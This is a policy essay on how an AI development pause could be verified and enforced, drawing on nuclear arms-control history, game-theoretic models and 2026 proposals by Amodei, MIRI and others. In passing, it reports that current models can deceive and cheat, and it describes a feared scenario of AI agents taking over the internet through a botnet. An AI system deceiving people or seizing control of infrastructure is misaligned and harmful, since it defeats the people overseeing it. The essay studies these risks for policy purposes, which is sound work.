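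The events of 1961 suggest another way around a pause. During the moratorium, Soviet engineers could prepare their test sites without breaking any promise, so the government then needed only to announce that it would resume testing. An AI developer could likewise spend a pause collecting data, writing training code and installing chips, then start a large training run on the day it left. Inspectors who looked only for forbidden training would correctly report that it was complying. The side that had prepared less would then have to scramble, as the American test crews did, though a company that had kept its researchers and data centres busy with permitted work should recover much faster than those crews did in the Pacific.

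### Can an uninspected pause lead to a treaty?

Supporters of moratoria see them as a first step toward a treaty. In a 2024 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the arms control specialist Simon Cleobury argues that a government can suspend an activity long before it could agree on a treaty's wording, and that doing so shows it is serious about negotiating one. Moratoria on nuclear tests preceded the talks that produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty has never entered into force, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification, so much of the restraint on testing now depends on the moratoria. Cleobury thinks moratoria become harder to break the longer they last, because other governments come to see restraint as normal.

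Cleobury also gives an example of failure. France, Russia, Britain and the United States have stopped producing nuclear material for weapons, but they have not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate a treaty banning its production. He concedes that moratoria usually have no verification, and warns that a country might secretly prepare to resume during its moratorium, as the Soviet Union did before 1961.

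The first test moratorium had mixed results. While it lasted, the two sides moved a little closer on some points. In the spring of 1961 the United States and Britain cut the number of inspections they wanted each year from 20 to 12, and by 1963 Washington was asking for seven, while the Soviet offer stayed at three. The moratorium also gave American scientists time and money to study how to detect underground explosions. But after it collapsed, Washington was reluctant to try another. The U.S. Department of State's *October 1961* records that Seaborg wrote to Rusk that month to oppose any return to an uncontrolled moratorium. The 1963 treaty covered only tests that each country could detect for itself, so the arms race continued underground, where inspectors would have been most useful. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty made underground testing routine.

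An uninspected AI pause would be safest if it were short enough to end before a secret programme could overtake those who had paused. Six months might be short enough for a pause between the United States and China, as long as Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, but a pause between American companies would have to be shorter. The parties could use that time to count chips and admit the first inspectors, and extend the pause only if they had done both. In 1958 Eisenhower tied renewal of the nuclear test moratorium to progress in the talks, which went on for almost three years without producing a single inspection. By then the Soviet test sites were ready.

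## What happens after cheating is found?

Discovering a secret programme only helps if somebody then stops it or responds to it, and inspectors usually can't do either. The IAEA can ask a country for explanations, suspend its technical aid and report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot physically stop a violation. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) reviews the eight countries whose breaches had reached the agency's board. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, wrote it for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Ordinary inspections exposed only two of the eight, North Korea and Egypt. Three countries confessed, and in the other three cases, including Iraq, the first evidence came from outside the agency.

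### Iraq after the 1991 war

Newspapers had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but according to an IAEA account, no hard information was available, and national governments held what little else was known. Proof came only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors powers well beyond those in Iraq's safeguards agreement. The inspectors started work in May, and on 18 July the IAEA's board declared Iraq in breach of that agreement.

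In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay estimated that the programme was worth perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They also estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

Iraq was slow to disclose its weapons programmes, even after it had been defeated in war. The Federation of American Scientists notes that until October 1991 Iraq described its weapons site at Al Atheer as a materials plant. Iraq released much more information only after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995. *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* reports that the UN's special commission spent most of its eight years getting Iraq to declare its programmes fully, with the help of repeated resolutions, sanctions and occasional air strikes.

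The case led to stronger inspection powers elsewhere. In 1997, six years after the discovery, the IAEA published a model for an Additional Protocol to its safeguards agreements. A country that accepts one has to report nuclear research even if it involves no nuclear material, and give inspectors access to every stage of the fuel cycle, from mining to waste. South Korea disclosed secret enrichment experiments while preparing its first declaration under its protocol. But the protocol is voluntary, and none of the eight countries that UNIDIR reviewed had one in force when it broke the rules. The protocol also improved only detection, and the IAEA still depends on other governments to act on what it finds.

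Inspectors got exceptional powers in Iraq because the country had just lost a war. Neither the United States nor China could force the other to accept such inspections after finding a secret AI programme.

### North Korea

North Korea submitted its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency in May 1992. Inspectors soon found that its plutonium and its nuclear waste did not match, which suggested that it had made plutonium it had not declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to store waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, its strongest tool. North Korea refused again and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

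The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found North Korea in breach on 1 April 1993. On 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, for a resolution that, according to a United Nations account, only invited North Korea to meet its obligations. In June the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

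The inspectors had taken their case from the first discrepancy to the Security Council in about a year, but serious consequences took far longer. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes how, in May 1994, North Korea hastily unloaded its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing what the fuel had been used for. The IAEA's board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the agency. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors and related plants in exchange for new power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

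In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium. Oil deliveries under the deal stopped, and in December North Korea cut the agency's seals and expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT in January 2003. In April the Security Council expressed its "concern". North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed sanctions.

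The freeze probably delayed North Korea's bomb, since the country's known reactor was shut down during that time. But the UN Security Council punished North Korea quickly only after it had tested a bomb, when punishment could no longer prevent the test.

### Russia's missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty had some of the closest inspections in arms control, but the inspections had stopped long before the dispute that ended the treaty. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity by 2008, began to tell Congress in late 2011, raised it with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014.

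According to American intelligence, Russia first fired the missile at issue, the 9M729, to a range of well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted when testing a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile to a range of less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon. An AI developer could similarly split forbidden work into jobs that each looked permitted.

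Russia denied the violation and later said the missile had a range of less than 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its MK-41 launchers, according to a timeline by the research organisation NTI (2019). The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute, and by then Russia had reportedly begun to deploy the missile. In December 2017 the United States announced economic measures against the companies involved and research on a missile of its own. The White House later said that diplomacy had lasted nearly six years and included more than 30 meetings.

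In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile, but the United States insisted that Russia destroy it and its launchers. The treaty lapsed on 2 August, freeing both countries from its limits. The United States left partly because of the violation, but President Trump also argued that the treaty put the country at a disadvantage against China, which it did not bind, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

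### Why has nobody demanded a challenge inspection?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, seems to offer a faster procedure. A member that suspects another can ask for clarification and, if its doubts remain after 60 days, call for a special session of the members. It can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The accused country can't refuse, and the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever demanded one, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's first five years.

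One reason is probably the risk of finding nothing. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a rival is cheating, and inspectors would find a real violation half the time. They would then find proof in 35% of cases. In the other 65%, the government should still think there is a 54% chance that the rival is cheating, but it would have publicly failed to prove it. The government might also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the rival could demand an inspection in return.

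An inspection right that goes unused becomes harder to invoke, because the first request would be an extraordinary accusation. UNIDIR suggests that this happened to the IAEA's special inspections. The agency has carried out only one in the eight cases, in Romania, which had asked for it. An agreement to pause AI could avoid this by giving each side a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, as the INF Treaty did, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

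Governments sometimes use force when they could request a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites on 14 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead.

| Case | First suspicion | Consequence | Time between them |
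|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Years before 1991 | Forced inspections from May 1991, after a war | Years |
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | Most technical aid suspended, June 1994 | About 2 years |
| | | UN sanctions, October 2006 | About 14 years |
| Iran's nuclear programme | By September 2002 | Security Council resolution, July 2006 | Nearly 4 years |
| Russia's 9M729 | By 2008 | Economic measures, December 2017 | About 9 years |
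| | | End of the treaty, August 2019 | About 11 years |
| Iran, chemical weapons | By 2002 | No challenge inspection | None followed |
| Syria, Douma attack | April 2018 | Air strikes | 7 days |

In Gan's main example, a paused leader has at most 12 months to respond, counted from the start of the cheating, not from the first suspicion. Only the air strikes in Syria came that quickly. The comparison is somewhat unfair because governments in the slower cases did not think they had only a year. Jim Mattis, the American defence secretary, said in early 2017 that Russia's missile would not give it a significant military advantage. Governments facing a secret AI programme might move faster, but they would have to act while the evidence was still in dispute.

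### Would a country really restart its own programme?

In Gan's model, a country that discovers a secret programme responds by resuming its own. This deters a cheater only if the cheater believes it will happen. Once the programme is discovered, the money spent on monitoring is gone, so the other country only has to compare racing with continuing to wait. Gan shows that it should restart if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

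Here χ is the share of strategic control the country expects from an open race. As before, Y is the value of survival and Z the value of control, c is the cost of developing AI and d the cost of pausing, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of catastrophe when one country advances and when both do. The left side is the control the country regains by racing, reduced by the chance that nobody survives. The right side is the extra cost plus the extra danger to everything else the country values.

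With the numbers from the earlier example, the control regained is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and danger come to 0.8, so the country restarts. A more dangerous race reduces the value of the control regained and increases the extra cost and danger.

The scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model has greater risks than that example. In it, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, while keeping to the pause for all 36 months carries a 2.3% chance. At 80%, with the example's other values, the control regained is worth only 0.4, while the extra cost alone is 0.6. The country would therefore rather wait, so better monitoring doesn't deter a cheater.

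Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. But the response window shrinks throughout the pause, and by month 10.4 deterrence needs more monitoring than the countries will pay for. Under the scenario's risks, an agreement can therefore be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a race carries a 28% chance, and the threat to race is credible from the first day. But the countries also gain less from pausing and will pay less for monitoring, so the agreement can be supported only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

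The more convincingly a government argues for a pause on the grounds that a race would probably end in disaster, the less its rival will therefore believe that it would restart. But the threat can deter cheating without being certain. In the milder example, deterrence needs a 32% chance that the cheater is discovered and the other side restarts. If the cheater thought a restart was only 50% likely after discovery, monitors would need a 64% chance of finding the programme in time. Leaders accused of letting a rival win might well restart even if it was unwise, and a cheater could not rule that out.

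A country could also make its threat more believable by keeping researchers and data centres ready. In the example, if the extra cost of development falls from 0.6 to 0.2, a country would still restart at a race risk of up to 67%, rather than 53%. But the same preparations would make it cheaper for that country to cheat.

### Sanctions, chips and sabotage

Other penalties avoid this problem because the country imposing them does not have to join a dangerous race. Sanctions are the most familiar, but the Security Council could not impose them on the United States or China, since each has a veto. Either country could restrict trade with the other on its own, at some cost to itself. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading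 with countries without it, which he considers uncertain. A cheater that expected a decisive advantage from AI might not care much about losing trade or its reputation.

Cutting off chips would affect the programme more directly, but the cheater would keep the chips it already had. In Gan's simulations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity from the start lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3. A cut-off that began only after the cheating was discovered would cause less delay. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten.

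Some proposals would have the parties share digital keys to each other's AI chips, so that any party could stop a violator's development by withholding its own key. This would be much faster than sanctions, but it would require purpose-built chips and would not stop work at a hidden site using smuggled chips. Governments might refuse such an arrangement because a rival could use the same keys to shut down ordinary services.

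Sabotage could stop a programme without its owner's cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating if necessary to overt cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. A similar threat could help to enforce a pause, though the paper does not propose one.

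In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford doubts that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or be confident that sabotage would stop it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the first problem, since a state might overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. A verified pause would help with this by setting a clearer line and giving inspectors access, but a saboteur would still have to find the hidden site and every copy of the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that technological advances can make deterrence temporary.

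The nuclear record suggests that a military strike can be quick without solving the problem. Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. Nine months later the IAEA told its board of claims that the building had been a reactor, but the board did not find Syria in breach until June 2011, and the Security Council took no action. Israel had also bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq built much of its secret programme over the next ten years. Neither Syria nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so a cheater might doubt that its rival would risk one.

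Sabotage that worked perfectly could also be a weak deterrent. In Gan's example, suppose the other side could disable a secret programme and restore the pause, with no further damage. The cheater would again have half the control and face the lower risk that comes with a pause. It would have wasted the 0.8 it spent on development, leaving it with 1.9, compared with 1.0 in an open race. Since being caught would do the cheater less harm, deterring it would require a 54% chance of finding the programme in time, up from 32% if discovery led to a race. The victim would much prefer a restored pause to a race, but would need better monitoring or an additional penalty to prevent cheating.

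### Leaving the agreement lawfully

A country that no longer wants to pause does not have to cheat if it can leave openly. Most of the agreements in Finke's survey allow withdrawal after a period of notice. Several arms treaties also require the departing country to say what extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
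| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| START | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan |

Finke proposes a notice period of four months, based on how quickly an outsider could build a frontier data centre. That is fairly short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements whose notice periods other researchers had compared.

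The reasoning assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's purchase of chips, that data centres will not become faster to build, and that an outsider is the main reason to leave. The last assumption has some precedent. Moscow was the United States' partner in both the INF Treaty and a treaty on missile defence, but the United States left the first partly because of China and the second, in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and "rogue" states.

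Lawful exit also warns the remaining members, while a secret breakout does not. Four months' notice would give them enough time to prepare their own restart, which takes at most two months in Gan's examples. But a country could cheat first and give notice later. A follower that was 12 months of work behind could work in secret for eight, announce its withdrawal and catch up on the day it became legally free. Notice would therefore need to trigger closer inspection, and inspectors would have to keep their access until the notice period ended.

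North Korea used the NPT's exit clause while under investigation. When it announced its withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that the notice it had suspended in 1993 had only one day left to run. According to the IAEA, neither the treaty's members nor the Security Council issued an agreed ruling on whether North Korea was still bound. An AI agreement could require a suspended notice period to restart from the beginning, and could delay any withdrawal while an inspection request is unresolved. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons similarly keeps a country at war bound until the war ends.

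A treaty could also leave out the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members then generally cannot leave unless they all agree or originally intended to allow withdrawal. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. He would omit the clause if no such outsider existed. But he warns that a government is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own decisions, and a government that could not leave openly would have more reason to stop complying in secret.

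## What do current proposals do about a rival that keeps going?

Current proposals have to deal with countries that never join a pause, members that cheat, and members that leave openly, which at least warns the others. The proposals ask for very different amounts of restraint. At one extreme, American companies slow down unilaterally, so China has made no commitment that it could break. At the other, every country stops, and one hidden programme could undo the agreement.

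### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He cited the acceleration in AI research and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved group of AI agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

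He saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. He thinks an extra year or two of such work, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts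 agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows.

Embedded evaluators would do most to help American companies check each other, because someone with an employee's access can find out what a company is training, while a satellite can only show that its data centre is busy. The evaluators would have to notice quickly if a company hadn't slowed down. If the leading company slowed to half speed and a rival with as much compute, two months behind, carried on at full speed, the rival would catch up in about four months even if it copied nothing. Evaluators who worked at the rival every day should notice well before then.

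The evaluators might still be unable to stop it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Evaluators in San Francisco would also learn nothing about a Chinese company or a secret government programme.

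Amodei mostly proposes to keep China behind. In November, he wrote that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also proposed five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

A slowdown of this kind could leave America ahead, but with much less time to respond to cheating if it later agreed to a full stop. In Gan's simpler formula, American companies that ran at half speed for two years would gain one of the extra years Amodei wants, and the gap with China would shrink to about 40% of its original size. If China's own research ran at 37% of the American pace, as its share of the world's compute suggests, the gap would settle at about a fifth of the original.

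The AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, which would let companies use at most 5% of their compute to make models stronger, handles an outsider the same way. China may keep going, but it would have weaker American models to copy. Auditors could check a share of compute more easily than a rate of progress, as long as they could tell safety research from other research.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that two leaders of competing companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories and warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Public approval is easy to give, though, and does not commit a company to slow down if a competitor doesn't.

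### MIRI's draft of a worldwide halt

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would stop countries from developing superintelligence until they could do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. People could keep using existing AI.

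The two compute rules depend on each other, because the ceiling works only if the coalition can find nearly all the chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get half of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach the ceiling, so small groups of unmonitored chips pose little threat. A hidden site with 20,000 H100-equivalents, the size that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, would reach it in little more than a day.

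A ceiling on compute also becomes weaker as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, after three years a run at MIRI's ceiling could match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to check because researchers can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a few chips. Monitors would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

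The coalition's main power over outsiders is its control of the chip supply. A country that refused to join would keep the chips it had but would struggle to get more, because few companies make them. Limiting new chips also makes the response window shrink more slowly. MIRI's halt has no fixed end date, so it needs such a limit more than a short pause would.

The draft concedes that it would give up beneficial AI, cost industry and investors money, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, end America's technological lead, and could help authoritarian governments in some ways. It argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

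### Asking for warning, or for a little time

Daley's agreement would require much less than a pause. The United States and China would only monitor each other's large training runs, so a cheater could gain from surprise but would still have to overtake a rival that had not stopped. This would make the agreement easier to keep, but it would leave most of the danger of a race in place. In Gan's example, an open race is four times as likely to end in catastrophe as a mutual pause.

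Governments could also start with a rough interim deal and improve it later. Finke's fixed-period pause, which members could leave with four months' notice, works this way, and Baker's advice to begin with incomplete verification fits it too.

An interim deal would have to make progress quickly. If a chip registry and inspectors took most of a year to set up, and China needed only eight months to catch up, China might overtake a paused America before inspectors finished their first count. Governments could reduce this risk by starting the registry before anyone paused, since a registry would not require limits on development.

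| Proposal | Who holds back | What monitors check | What limits a defector's gain | Answer to outsiders | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Companies in democracies, later other countries | Safety practices and training | The leader keeps moving | Chip controls and talks | Companies move on once outside evaluators confirm the safeguards |
| AI Futures Project's slowdown | American companies | Shares of compute | The leader keeps moving, with less for others to copy | They may continue | The US government |
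| MIRI's draft | Every country it can bring in | Chips, training and research | Few unmonitored chips, no new algorithms | No access to new chips | A judgement that development is safe |
| Daley's agreement | Nobody | Large training runs | Rivals keep developing | Not its main concern | No halt to lift |
| Finke's fixed-period pause | Member countries | Training above a compute limit | Members can restart | Members can leave at four months' notice | A set date, then agreed conditions |

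### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg called AI arms control a disastrous mistake. Amodei makes a similar but milder case against stopping. In an essay from early 2026, he wrote that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop without a means of enforcement. In November, he repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

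Opponents of arms control have a strong historical example. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme while the United States destroyed its weapons. Opponents can also argue that any agreement would constrain America more than China, since staff at American companies talk to journalists and sue their employers. If a secret American project of 300 people had a 78% chance of being reported within a year, a Chinese project of the same size whose members were each a tenth as likely to talk would have a 14% chance.

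This is a good argument against a pause that relies on whistleblowers or on promises alone. It is weaker against a pause with inspectors, who can count chips as well in an authoritarian country as in a democratic one if the government lets them in. The Soviet Union cheated on a convention that had no inspections, but later admitted resident inspectors under the INF Treaty. Refusing all restraint does not keep American technology out of Chinese hands either, because technology leaks from an open country during a race too.

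In the models, a leader can slow down a great deal before a weaker follower overtakes it, so they give less support to opponents of a slowdown by American companies alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He lists the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security proposals among the bills Amodei supports. America's lead could disappear if China's own research is much stronger than its compute suggests, or if a Chinese agency steals the latest models.

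### Does the leader give up the most?

Under a mutual pause, the leader gives up a race it expects to win, and under MIRI's draft America would lose its lead altogether. Gan's main example leaves out the leader's loss because it gives both countries an equal chance in an open race.

Suppose instead that America expected to gain three quarters of the strategic control by racing, but only half under a pause. With Gan's other numbers, America would still do better to pause if an open race carried more than a 17.5% chance of catastrophe. If America were certain to win the race, that threshold would rise to 34%. An American official who puts the risk at 5% could therefore reasonably reject a pause that a colleague who puts it at 40% would accept.

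Undetected cheating would also hurt the leader more. At Gan's 40% risk, a leader that expected three quarters of the control would get a payoff of 1.6 from an open race but 0.6 if it paused while its rival raced, a loss of 1.0. Two equal rivals would each risk losing only 0.4. The leader therefore has good reason to demand stricter verification.

But America could pause without giving up its lead. If the agreement froze chips as well as models, and America therefore kept its three-quarters share, a pause would be worth 3.4 to America. Racing would be worth at most 2.8, even if it were no more dangerous than pausing. Beijing would then face the difficulty, because it would have to accept a permanent disadvantage or trust that the freeze would end.

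A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and some people who might otherwise have lived would die during a long pause. A slowdown would sacrifice less of this benefit than a halt. Supporters of a halt reply that people must survive the technology to benefit from it, so the disagreement again depends on how large the risk is.

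### Do the companies just want to protect themselves?

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want AI companies to police themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, has had two profitable quarters in a row, is preparing to go public and boasts of a $30 trillion market. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) argues that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

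A slowdown could suit Anthropic by preserving its position and reducing what it has to spend on the next model, and tighter export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain why Altman and Musk support a slowdown, since their companies would not want to freeze Anthropic's lead. They might support it because a slower leader is easier to catch, or because they share the worry about frontier AI.

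Amodei could be right about the danger whatever his motives. They matter more for the design of the rules, because a company should not set its own speed limit or judge whether it has kept to it. Outside evaluators partly address this problem, and Amodei wants governments to require them at every frontier company. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection from regulators would be unlikely to take either position.

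Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic because he thinks its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that it encourages others to race by racing itself. He also says Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful companies can make the risks very small. If that is wrong, development would still be too dangerous even after evaluators confirmed that every company had followed the rules.

Suspicion about motives also makes defection more likely. Companies have more reason to evade pacing if they see it as a way to protect the leader, as do governments that must hold back while a rival cuts off their chip supply. Washington could offer to relax export controls in return for Chinese restraint, but that offer may be losing value. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military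 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind.

### How far have governments gone?

Between September and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and American companies made voluntary promises about safety. None of these steps limits frontier development or lets either country verify what the other is building.

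President Trump did not take up the calls for a slowdown. On 24 September, before receiving President Xi Jinping at the White House, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the meeting.

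The two governments nevertheless agreed during the visit to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

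During a pause, a government that saw unexplained construction or heard a rumour of secret training could use an incident channel to ask about it privately before accusing anyone or restarting its own programme. But the other government could refuse to answer, or lie, and the channel gives nobody the right to visit the site. A country running a secret programme would also be unlikely to report an accident that revealed it.

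On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

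Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, confirms that the accord creates no legally binding rules. If the auditors get real access, companies and the government could learn how to check what happens inside a frontier laboratory. But the auditors will check safety procedures, and a company can pass such an audit while building stronger models as fast as it likes.

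Bessent set modest aims for the next meeting with China. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, Washington announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. These restrictions were the closest thing to a limit on frontier AI that autumn, but the United States imposed them on China unilaterally.

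Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulations and would not allow them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi again asked the two countries to address the security risks together.

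The most specific result concerned military use. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Both agreements concern how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep them while training the most powerful model it could. They would also be very hard to check, since inspectors cannot tell from a missile launch whether an officer considered the decision or just pressed a button.

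Bessent also said the agreement did not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.
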